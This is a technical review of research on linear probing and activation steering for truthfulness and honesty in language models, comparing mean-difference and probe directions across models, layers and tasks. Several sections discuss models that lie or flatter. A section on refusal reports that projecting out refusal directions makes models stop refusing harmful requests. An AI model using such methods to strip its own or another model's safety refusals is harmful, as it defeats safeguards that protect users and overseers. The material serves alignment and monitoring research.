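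They used one layer, a little before the middle, in each of three models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truthfulness, they fitted the directions on half of the TruthfulQA questions and tested them on the other half. They scored each direction as a probe by its AUROC in separating true answers from false ones. To score it for steering, they measured how much it changed the difference in log-likelihood between the true answer and the most likely false one. They ran the same tests for sentiment, using Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses.

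Steering harder usually has a larger effect, so a fair comparison has to control for strength. Sadeghi and Becker measured how much steering along each direction changed the model's next-word predictions on 200 unrelated sentences from Wikipedia, using the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the predictions stay the same. They tried six strengths for each direction and interpolated to find the strength at which it caused the same small disturbance as the others, so no direction had an advantage merely from disrupting the model more.

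The table shows the results for truthfulness. In the main test, the steering prompt contained an instruction that the probe's texts lacked. The last column shows the results of a second test without that instruction.

| Model | Highest AUROC | Best λ for probing | Best λ for steering | Steering effect at λ = τ, relative to the mean difference | Same, without the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
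| Llama | 0.960 | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Qwen | 0.961 | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Gemma | 0.968 | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.30 |

At λ = τ, where the probes were at or near their best, their directions steered Llama and Qwen only about a quarter as strongly as the mean difference did. In Llama, the mean difference raised the true answer's log-likelihood advantage over the false answer by 0.33, which multiplies its odds by about 1.4, compared with about 1.07 for the probe's direction.

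Sadeghi and Becker can largely predict this weakness by assuming that a push affects the answer only through its component along the mean difference. The cosine similarity between the probe's direction and the mean difference was between 0.25 and 0.46, and the limit on side effects allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard. From this they predict an effect of 0.38 in Llama and 0.33 in Qwen, somewhat above what they measured.

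It also helps to explain why Herbster and colleagues could steer Llama-3.3-70B well with logistic regression, since their vector nearly matched the mean difference.

Gemma fits the assumption less well. Its mean difference was a poor probe (AUROC 0.596) but steered about as strongly as Qwen's. Without the instruction, the mean difference lost two-thirds of its steering effect, and the direction at λ = τ steered better. The best steering direction was still closer to the mean difference than the best probe was, but the mean difference was no longer a good choice.

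Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, for truthfulness and for sentiment, with a coarser set of six directions. The direction that steered best was closer to the mean difference than the direction that probed best in 59 of the 60 combinations of model, depth and concept. The exception was an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference didn't steer truthfulness at all. In 55 of those 59, the range of directions that steered about as well as the best one didn't overlap with the range that probed about as well as the best one. The pattern also held in the four cases where they could match the side effect while rotating activations towards a direction instead of adding it.

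The size of the effect varies more than the ranking of the directions. For sentiment, the best probes steered about as well as the mean difference in the main test, and directions between the two did 27% to 56% better. Much of that advantage disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker probed and steered on the same texts. For truthfulness, a direction between the two clearly beat the mean difference at some layers, but not at the layers they had chosen in advance. Their results therefore don't establish a value of λ that can be used without testing it.

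### Layers that reveal truth but barely respond to steering

The mismatch between detection and steering is more striking in the sweep over depths. In Gemma, the best probe for truthfulness had an AUROC of 0.968 at layer 21 and 0.964 at layer 27, while the steering effect of the mean difference fell from 0.56 to 0.05. In Llama, the effect fell from 0.33 at layer 14 to 0.01 at layer 28, where probes still reached 0.937. Other directions in the family did little better there. At these later layers, a developer could detect true answers well but have almost no influence on which answer the model prefers.

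One likely reason is that little computation remains in the layers above. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) points out that the computations that produced a signal have already happened by the final layer. Changing the signal there doesn't repeat them.

Detection also transfers between models better than steering does. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the models' activations on neutral text. A mapped truthfulness probe kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe, while a mapped mean difference kept only 44% to 69% of the steering effect. AUROC hides some of the loss in probing when it is near its maximum, but probing still kept more than steering for all six pairs of models on a measure without that limit. However, the maps fitted the TruthfulQA texts poorly, which may explain part of the weaker steering.

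Sadeghi and Becker tested only single directions, and steering along several at once might work better than any one direction in their family. They measured how steering changed the model's preference between supplied answers, which can shift without changing what the model writes. Their labels record whether answers are true, so the experiment does not show how steering would affect a model's lies.

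### General and domain-specific directions

Ying and colleagues found a different split, between directions that work in every domain and directions that work in only one. They took both kinds from their stratified nullspace projection and tested them in Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA. They paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type from a different question, such as another person's name. They measured how steering changed the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one.

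Ying and colleagues applied every direction at layer 15 with the same multiplier, −2. (The minus sign presumably means that the fitted directions point towards falsehood.) On average, the domain-specific directions raised the log-odds of the correct answer by 0.05, which increases the odds by about 5%. The general direction lowered the log-odds by 0.07, which reduces the odds by about 7%. Both effects are small. Steering had almost no effect when the model favoured the wrong answer before steering, and the largest effect when it already strongly favoured the correct one. Ying and colleagues accept that steering adjusted the model's confidence without reliably changing its answers.

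Their suggestion that the general direction merely combines domain-specific ones would explain a weak effect. If the general direction is the sum of 14 directions of equal length at right angles to each other, a push of length 1 along it moves the activation by only 1/√14, or about 0.27, along each. The push would be weak in every domain, but it would still help a little with factual questions, so this alone can't explain a negative effect.

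Their other explanation does account for the sign. SimpleQA tests only factual recall, so it favours the many domain-specific directions that came from data sets of facts. The general direction also had to separate sycophantic from honest answers, and the direction specific to sycophancy lowered the score even more than the general one did. The general direction might do better on average across questions about facts, flattery and concealment, but Ying and colleagues did not test steering on such a mixture.

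The fitting method also limits the comparison, because both kinds of direction came from trained classifiers, which Sadeghi and Becker would expect to steer weakly. Using the same multiplier doesn't guarantee equal side effects either. The general direction raised the probability of both answers, and of the wrong one more, which could partly reflect a broader disturbance. Ying and colleagues conclude that general directions may be useful for monitoring but not for steering. Their experiment shows this for only one general direction on one kind of question. The average of the mean differences from all the domains would be a better candidate for steering, but it remains untested.

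### Why one study prefers the Fisher discriminant

In *Search for Truth from Reasoning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion from Sadeghi and Becker. Their method, DynaSteer, steers a model while it works through a problem, and works better with the Fisher (or linear) discriminant than with the mean difference.

"Truth" here means that a line of reasoning is heading for the correct answer. Wang and colleagues stopped a model partway through maths problems, at sentences where its next words were uncertain, and sampled ten continuations from each. They labelled a sentence true if all ten reached the correct answer and false if none did, and discarded the rest. In the attention heads where probes worked best, they then clustered the differences between true and false activations and fitted a direction for each cluster.

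The table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved with each kind of direction. The first three tests are mathematics and the last two are programming.

| Test | No steering | Mean difference | Fisher discriminant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.6 | 81.5 | 82.9 |
| MATH500 | 69.2 | 72.6 | 74.8 |
| AMC23 | 40.0 | 42.5 | 47.5 |
| HumanEval+ | 65.2 | 65.9 | 67.7 |
| MBPP+ | 50.3 | 52.9 | 54.5 |

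The mean difference helps on every test, and the discriminant helps more. The gaps are modest. The five-point gap on AMC23 amounts to two of its 40 problems.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because DynaSteer uses its direction for two jobs. It adds the direction to the activation, but it first projects the activation onto the same direction to decide how hard to push. The strength is

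α tanh(max(0, (*m* − *w·h*)/*s*))

where *w* is the direction, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of true examples. Suppose *m* is 3 and *s* is 1. An activation that scores 3 or more receives no push. One that scores 2 receives 0.76α, and one that scores −1 receives almost the full α.

Setting the strength of the push is a detection task, so the discriminant should be better at it. When Wang and colleagues used the mean difference, they pushed correct reasoning 39% as strongly as incorrect reasoning, because the scores of the two overlapped. The discriminant reduced the overlap. Its better results may therefore come from pushing correct reasoning less, even if the mean difference is the better vector to add. Their comparison changed the vector for both setting the strength and pushing, so it can't separate these effects. They could separate them by setting the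 strength with the discriminant and pushing along the mean difference.

Their discriminant may also lie partway towards the mean difference. To make the covariance matrix invertible, they replace it with (1 − ζ)Σ + ζ*I*. This gives the same direction as Sadeghi and Becker get with λ = ζ/(1 − ζ). Depending on ζ, it could fall in the range where Sadeghi and Becker found steering strongest. Neither the table nor the formula shows that a pure probe direction is the best one to add.

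### Directions that predict correct reasoning without improving it

Replacing a probe's direction with the mean difference doesn't always make steering work. Nwadike and colleagues trained a model with only 3 million parameters to play an arithmetic game. The model receives six numbers and a target, combines two numbers at a time, and can return to an earlier state when it abandons an attempt. Because the game is simple, they could calculate exactly, after every step, whether the target was still reachable.

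Nwadike and colleagues looked for two kinds of correctness in the activations: whether the target was still reachable and whether the final answer would be right. Linear probes predicted final-answer correctness above chance early in an attempt, and their AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end. They also computed mean differences and trained vectors directly to make correct final answers more likely. They report that none of the three methods produced a direction that consistently improved the model's reasoning.

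The failure of the directly trained vectors is the most informative result, since it means the other two methods didn't fail merely because they were optimised for detection. But the model is small and was trained on a single game, so it may be a poor guide to large language models, which DynaSteer did improve somewhat.

Another reason to expect steering to fail has little to do with how the direction was found. Suppose a model has to reach 425 and has only the numbers 2 and 3 left. Changing its activations can't make 425 reachable. Pushing them towards "reachable" might only make the model continue when it should go back. Similarly, adding a truth direction to the activations for a false statement makes a model treat the statement as true, but doesn't correct it.

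Honesty steering could fail in the same way. If a direction represents whether the answer so far is honest, pushing along it during a lie might make the model process the lie as an honest answer. For steering to help, the direction has to influence what the model says next. Detection accuracy on finished answers does not show whether it does.

### Detecting with one vector and steering with another

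A direction can therefore be useful for monitoring even if it can't steer the model. Monitoring only requires scores that separate honest from dishonest text in the cases where the probe will be used, whether or not later layers use the direction. A failed steering experiment is not a reason to discard such a probe. The reverse also happens in Gemma, where the mean difference steers well but would make a poor detector.

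Sadeghi and Becker tried using different vectors for detection and steering. They asked each of their three models 4,000 trivia questions, six times per question, and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. They then took the difference in mean activation between questions the model never answered correctly and those it answered correctly at least once. The model declined to answer most of the questions in the first group, so the vector largely points towards declining.

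Adding this vector made the models decline more of the questions to which they had given a wrong and unstable answer. The increase was 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. A random vector with the same side effect produced increases of 7, 9 and 1 points, respectively. The steering also made Llama decline 7% of the questions it had answered correctly.

They then used a probe from their family to choose which questions to steer, but still steered along the mean difference. In Llama, this reduced the loss of correct answers from about 7% to 2% and kept 65% of steering's benefit. In Qwen, it reduced the loss from 3% to about 1% and kept 84% of the benefit. Gemma had already lost few correct answers. The probe was not always the best way to choose questions. In Llama, a simpler rule based on how uncertain the model was about its first word kept 90% of the benefit, with less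 than half the original loss of correct answers.

Neither way of choosing a direction helps much with confident errors. When a model had repeated the same wrong answer in at least four of its five extra attempts, steering on every question made it decline to answer only 2 to 5 percentage points more often.

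## What steering along one direction changes and what it misses

Adding a vector to an activation moves the activation along that vector and leaves its components at right angles to the vector unchanged. So if a model represents truth or honesty in more than one dimension, steering along one direction changes only part of the representation. The result can be a combination of values that no honest text would produce. Whether the model then behaves more honestly depends on which parts of the representation its later layers use.

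### How one push moves affirmative and negated statements

As an example, we can use the two-direction model of Bürger and colleagues, again assuming that t_G and t_P are at right angles and have lengths 1 and 1.5. We describe each activation by its position along t_G and then along t_P, measured from the average for affirmative or negated statements, whichever applies. The positions therefore leave out the presence of "not" itself. True affirmative statements are at (1, 1.5) and true negated ones are at (1, −1.5).

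The mean difference is (2, 3) when fitted on affirmative statements and (2, 0) when fitted on an even mixture of affirmative and negated statements. The table shows what each does to a false statement.

| Statement | Start | After adding (2, 3) | After adding (2, 0) | Position of a true statement of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False affirmative | (−1, −1.5) | (1, 1.5) | (1, −1.5) | (1, 1.5) |
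| False negated | (−1, 1.5) | (1, 4.5) | (1, 1.5) | (1, −1.5) |

Adding the vector (2, 3) moves a false affirmative statement exactly to the position of the true ones. But it moves a false negated statement to (1, 4.5), where no statements normally lie, so its distance to the true negated statements grows from 3.6 to 6. The general direction (2, 0), which comes from balanced data, moves the false negated statement to (1, 1.5), the position of true affirmative statements. This push is correct along t_G for both kinds of statement but leaves both with the wrong value along t_P.

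The error along t_P matters only if later layers use t_P. Call the two coordinates *x* and *y*, and suppose the model treats a negated statement as true when one of the following scores is positive.

| Score that later layers use for negated statements | False statement, unsteered | After adding (2, 3) | After adding (2, 0) | True statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *x* − *y* | −2.5 | −3.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
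| −*y* | −1.5 | −4.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

With the first score, both pushes work and t_P doesn't matter. With the second score, the push along t_G helps but is too weak, and a push of more than 2.5 would be enough. With the third score, pushing along t_G has no effect at any strength, and pushing along the vector fitted on affirmative statements makes the result worse. The third score matches the suggestion that t_P records association, which the model reverses when it processes "not".

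The closest evidence on which score is right comes from a reasoning task. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini Instruct an assumption such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and asked whether the claim "John visited PlaceA" must be true, must be false or can't be determined. If the two sentences describe the same event, the claim is true when both are affirmative or both are negated. The assumption's polarity settles whether the event took place, regardless of any "not" in the claim, so it corresponds to τ*p* for the claim.

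Doan and colleagues used distributed alignment search to swap a 64-dimensional subspace of an activation between two prompts. Even in the control condition where it worked least well, swapping the subspace for the assumption's polarity at the last token of the claim produced the predicted answer in 70% of cases in Qwen and 68% in Phi. At the token just before the answer, those figures fell to 15% and 42%. Swapping a separate subspace for the result of the comparison worked in at least 99% of cases at both tokens.

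The models therefore seem to use something like *y* for a while and then carry forward mainly the result. Steering before that point would have to suit the sentence's polarity, but steering afterwards would not. This agrees with Poulis and colleagues' finding that t_P fades with depth. However, the facts in this task come from the prompt rather than the model's training, and swapping 64 dimensions doesn't show how many the model needs. The subspace for the result might also represent only the decision to answer "true" or "false".

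### Why a fixed sum of vectors is still one vector

Adding both directions at fixed strengths still steers along one direction, because *a*t_G + *b*t_P is itself a single vector. In the example, false affirmative statements need a push of (2, 3) and false negated ones need (2, −3), and no fixed choice of *a* and *b* supplies both. The same limit applies to a sum of ten honesty vectors, each fitted on a different kind of lie. The sum may well work better than any of the ten, but it pushes every input in the same direction.

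Steering along more directions helps if the strength along each one depends on the input. In the example, a rule could push by 2 along t_G whenever a statement is false, and by 3 along t_P with a sign that depends on whether the statement is negated. The rule then has to detect both falsehood and negation correctly.

The gated rules of Herbster and colleagues adjust the strength to the input, but only along one direction, so they fail on the same inputs as the probe that sets the strength. For example, a mirror rule based on (2, 3), with its boundary at the centre, leaves the false negated statement unchanged because it scores 0.69, but steers the true negated statement, which scores −0.69.

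The number of directions also matters when a researcher projects out a subspace. Removing t_G alone leaves the statements at (0, 1.5) or (0, −1.5), and later layers can still separate true from false by combining *y* with whether the statement contains "not". Removing both directions moves all four kinds of statement to (0, 0).

Projection can suppress a behaviour that depends on some feature being present, but it is less useful for making a model honest because it moves an activation only to the midpoint between honest and dishonest text. Projection would be more promising if a model had a separate feature for the intent to mislead, since removing that feature might stop the dishonesty.

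### How much a steering direction changes with the question

A single vector works best when the difference between honest and dishonest activations is similar for every input. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how similar the corresponding differences are for 20 concepts in three models with 2, 27 and 70 billion parameters. ("Rank-1" means along one direction.) The concepts range from humour and flattery to an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge, but they do not include honesty.

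For each concept, a language model wrote five pairs of opposite instructions, and the researchers applied each pair to 100 questions. This gave 500 difference vectors per layer, and their mean was the steering vector. To find out why the 500 vectors disagree, Robertson and colleagues scaled each one to length 1 and split it into four parts:

*v*ₚᵩ = *m* + *a*ₚ + *b*ᵩ + *c*ₚᵩ

Here *m* is the average over all 500 vectors, *a*ₚ depends only on the pair of instructions, *b*ᵩ depends only on the question, and *c*ₚᵩ is the remainder for that combination. On average, the instructions accounted for 16% of the variation around *m*, the questions for 42%, and the remainder for 42%. Robertson and colleagues conclude that a concept's direction differs between contexts and that no single vector works in all of them.

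The questions account for 42% of the disagreement between the difference vectors, so their share of the vectors' squared length depends on how much the vectors disagree. If pairs of difference vectors have an average cosine similarity of 0.9, the disagreement makes up only about 10% of their squared length, and the questions account for about 4%. At an average similarity of 0.2, the questions would account for about 34%. A single vector would work well in the first case and badly in the second, although the questions' share of the disagreement is 42% in both.

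Chance also accounts for some of the 42%. With five pairs of instructions and 100 questions, if the vectors were random, about 20% of the variation would be attributed to the questions, 1% to the instructions and 79% to the remainder. The standard correction reduces the questions' share to roughly 30%. The activations are also averaged over the words of the model's answers, so part of *b*ᵩ may reflect what the answers are about rather than how the model represents the concept.

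Robertson and colleagues use a ratio they call granularity to predict how well one vector will steer. Granularity is the average cosine similarity between difference vectors for the same question, divided by the average over all pairs of vectors. A value well above 1 means different instructions give similar directions for the same question, but the direction changes from question to question. A value below 1 means vectors for the same question are less alike than vectors in general, so the direction depends more on the instructions than on the question.

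In the two-direction example, half the questions would give the vector (2, 3) and the other half (2, −3). These vectors have a cosine similarity of −0.38, so the average similarity over all pairs would be about 0.31 and the granularity about 3.25. The highest granularity Robertson and colleagues report for any concept is 1.30, so none of their concepts has a direction that changes as much between contexts as the truth direction does in the example.

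Higher granularity correlated with worse steering at the best layer and strength (−0.46) and with a longer search for good settings (0.44). Both correlations are moderate, and the first explains about a fifth of the variation in steering results. The two concepts closest to honesty are "hallucinating" (making up facts with confidence) and "sycophantic". The best score is out of 100 and averages how strongly the answers show the concept and how coherent they are, so a coherent answer with no trace of the concept would score about 50.

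| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinating: granularity | 0.89 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Hallucinating: best score | 72.7 | 91.3 | 84.6 |
| Sycophantic: granularity | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.06 |
| Sycophantic: best score | 64.0 | 84.8 | 67.6 |

In all three models, flattery depended more on the question, and a single vector induced it less effectively. Ying and colleagues similarly found that probes for other kinds of truth transfer poorly to sycophantic lies. These results suggest that one honesty vector might reduce made-up facts more reliably than flattery. But the steering experiments induced the bad behaviour, and reversing a vector that makes a model flatter people won't necessarily stop it from flattering them.

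Robertson and colleagues mainly argue that a useful vector often exists, and that the difficulty is finding the right layer and strength, which differ between concepts. This argument is more favourable to single vectors than their analysis of variation. They cut the average number of trials needed to come close to the best result from 13.7 to 8.2 by searching only the 15 layers where the difference vectors, measured just before the model starts its answer, agreed most. A study that tries one layer and reports weak steering may therefore have missed a vector that works at another layer.

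For eight concepts, they also steered along the direction in which the questions' average vectors differed most, and the score fell by 18.8 points. In the worked example, the direction that separates (2, 3) from (2, −3) is t_P, and a fixed push along t_P helps one kind of statement while harming the other, which explains why the score fell. They did not test steering with several vectors whose strengths depend on the input, so their evidence that some concepts need more than one direction comes from how activations vary, not from better steering with more directions.

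### What experiments on refusal show

Researchers have compared different numbers of steering directions more directly for refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) studies two kinds of refusal. In safety refusal, the model declines a harmful request because of its training. In general refusal, it declines a harmless one, such as a request to explain nuclear fission, because the prompt tells it to refuse everything.

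They collected 200 contrasts for each kind. For safety refusal, these were harmful and harmless requests. For general refusal, they were refusing and helpful replies to the same harmless request. From the differences in activation at the last token, they extracted 1, 2, 3 or 5 directions in three ways:

- *k*-means clustering sorts the differences into groups and uses each group's average. With one group, this is the mean difference.
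- Singular value decomposition finds the directions that account for most of the differences.
- Principal component analysis does the same after subtracting the mean difference.

The tests used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the additive test, steering had to make the model refuse 50 harmless requests. In the projection test, the researchers removed the directions in the middle third of the layers, and the model had to stop refusing. This test had four settings with 50 requests each: harmful requests alone, harmful requests with an instruction to refuse harmful ones, harmful requests with an instruction to refuse everything, and harmless requests with the same instruction to refuse everything. A response counted as a success only if it was also coherent.

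Adding a single direction induced safety refusal, and removing it suppressed refusal of harmful requests. Using more directions improved neither result much. All three extraction methods worked in Qwen, but principal component analysis failed in Llama. One likely reason is that this method discards the mean difference, which all the contrasts share.

General refusal was much harder to control. In Llama, additive steering stopped improving at about three directions, and removing even five did not stop the model from refusing in any of the four settings. In Qwen, removing the directions changed the refusals but made many responses incoherent. The directions for safety refusal did little to suppress general refusal in either model. Wang, Miehling and colleagues conclude that general refusal has a richer structure, which five dimensions don't capture.

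The projection test is better evidence of how many dimensions refusal needs than the additive steering test, because it removes up to five dimensions at once. For additive steering, the researchers chose the strengths on a validation set and used them for every request. By the fixed-sum argument, the model received the same single vector each time, and having more directions to combine only gave the researchers more vectors to choose from. If five directions had beaten one in this test, it would have shown that the mean difference was not the best single vector, but not that refusal needs five dimensions.

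Even so, the failure to suppress general refusal may come from removing the wrong directions rather than too few. The contrasts for general refusal use activations from the end of a finished reply, when the model has already refused, so the directions may represent the text of a refusal and have little to do with the decision to refuse. Removing fifty such directions might not stop the model from refusing either. In Llama, the effect levels off at three directions, which also fits this explanation better, because removing more should keep helping if too few were the problem.

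The samples are also small. With 50 requests and three responses to each, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of 8 to 14 percentage points, depending on how similar the three responses are. Small gains from a second or third direction would be hard to detect.

A model can refuse or lie either because of its training or because of an instruction. A vector that controls trained refusals can fail on instructed ones, and Cooney and colleagues show that probes for instructed lies do much worse on trained lies. Someone who has used steering to stop a model from lying when instructed to should therefore expect to test trained lies separately.

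The number of dimensions found for refusal probably doesn't apply to honesty. A refusal usually appears in the first few words, and a judge can recognise it from the text alone. A lie can occur anywhere in a long answer, and a judge can recognise it only by knowing what the model represents as true.

The contrasts used to find the directions also differ. Safety refusal, where one direction worked, has a natural set of inputs that trigger it, while most honesty vectors, like those for general refusal, come from instructed contrasts. But Herbster and colleagues steered several kinds of lie with one vector from instructed contrasts, perhaps because they averaged activations over the whole answer instead of taking the last token. The failure on general refusal is therefore no reason to expect steering along one direction to fail for honesty.

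### What more directions cost

Finding each extra direction requires data that isolate it. For example, a researcher who wants separate directions for denying facts, flattering users and hiding a trained habit needs matched honest and dishonest examples of each. The second and third directions are also usually smaller than the first, so noise affects them more.

The number of settings to search grows exponentially with the number of directions. Robertson and colleagues tried nine strengths per layer for a single direction. At that rate, two directions give 81 combinations per layer and five give 59,049. For each trial, they generated 100 answers and had another model grade them. The project took about 4,000 hours of GPU time, including exploratory work, even though they steered along only one direction at a time. If the strengths depend on the input, a trained rule has to replace the search,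 and training it requires its own examples.

It is less clear whether more directions also cause more side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 ways of controlling a model on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with up to 500 concepts. Stronger steering generally did more harm to fluency, knowledge, reasoning and safety. Any steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than a well-written prompt also caused more harm overall.

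The closest comparison between one direction and several is between ReFT-r1, which learns one direction, and LoReFT, which learns a small subspace, though the two methods differ in other ways too. The table shows their results on Gemma-2-2B, along with results for the mean difference and for a prompt that a language model wrote. All figures are changes on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in showing the concept | Loss in relevance to the request | Loss in fluency |
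|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| ReFT-r1 (one learned direction) | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| LoReFT (learned subspace) | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The subspace method made answers express the concepts much more strongly and harmed fluency less, but it took them further off topic. The extra dimensions may not be the reason for these differences, because the two learned methods are also trained differently. In Wang, Miehling and colleagues' projection tests, removing three or five directions made Qwen less coherent, even when the directions were those for safety refusal. So extra dimensions can be harmless or damaging, depending on what else the model uses them for.

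In the larger Gemma model, the mean difference reached a relatively large share of its full effect with only a few training examples, whereas ReFT-r1 needed many more. This is an advantage for honesty, where examples are scarce. But the mean difference's full effect was small, so its effect with few examples was also small.

Steering at several layers may be a simpler improvement than adding directions. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) varies the steering strength across layers along a bell curve that peaks at one layer. On the MASK honesty benchmark, six of seven models were more honest with this method than with no steering or single-layer steering. Someone still has to choose the curve's height, width and centre.

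### Checks for steering along one honesty direction

The honest and dishonest examples used to fit the direction should contain equal shares of negated sentences, replies that obey an instruction, and characters with a reason to lie. In the worked example, even balanced data could not give one vector that suits both kinds of statement, so it is worth also fitting a separate direction to each kind of example. A single vector is reasonable if these directions agree, but it will be a compromise if they agree only within each kind of lie. Granularity measures this agreement from stored activations, before any steering experiment.

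Tests should include kinds of lying that were not used to fit the vector or choose its layer and strength. For example, a vector fitted on instructed lies could be tuned on games, then tested on flattery and on lies learned in training. Tests should also include honest answers to similar questions, because steering that makes a lying model honest may make honest answers worse. In the earlier example, the vector fitted on affirmative statements moves a true negated statement from (1, −1.5) to (3, 1.5). This lowers the statement's result on the second score in the earlier table from 2.5 to 1.5.

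Steering along a random direction with the same side effect shows how much change any push would cause. Sadeghi and Becker looked at trivia questions where a model's main answer was wrong but at least one of five further attempts was right. Steering towards "unknown" corrected 11% of those wrong answers in Llama, 3% in Qwen and 3% in Gemma, while a random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. The higher figure for Llama alone doesn't show that the vector helps the model recall facts. There were only 33 to 71 such questions per model, and Sadeghi and Becker interpret the changes as small pushes on answers that were nearly tied.

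A random vector in a space of thousands of dimensions is a weak control, however, because it mostly points where activations hardly vary. For a stricter control, Yang and colleagues shuffle the labels of the training examples before taking the mean difference, which gives a meaningless direction that still reflects how the examples vary. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad add a control on the output side by comparing how much steering changes the probabilities of correct words and of random words. A direction that only disturbs the model's predictions should change both about equally.

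Finally, anyone who suspects that one direction is not enough can compare it with several. A fair comparison has four steps:

1. Fit one direction and a set of *k* directions on the same data.
2. Allow each method the same number of trials to find its layers and strengths.
3. Scale each method so that it changes the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount, as Sadeghi and Becker do for single directions.
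4. On held-out kinds of lying, compare a fixed push along one direction, a push along one direction whose strength depends on the input, and a push along *k* directions whose strengths depend on the input.

The second method is needed because varying the strength may help by itself. Only an improvement from the second method to the third supports using more directions, and *k* random directions under the same rule should not produce the same improvement. Methods that disturb unrelated text equally may still disturb the tested answers by different amounts, so the comparison should also report accuracy on ordinary questions. It should include a plain instruction to be honest too, since prompts did so well in the tests by Yang and colleagues.
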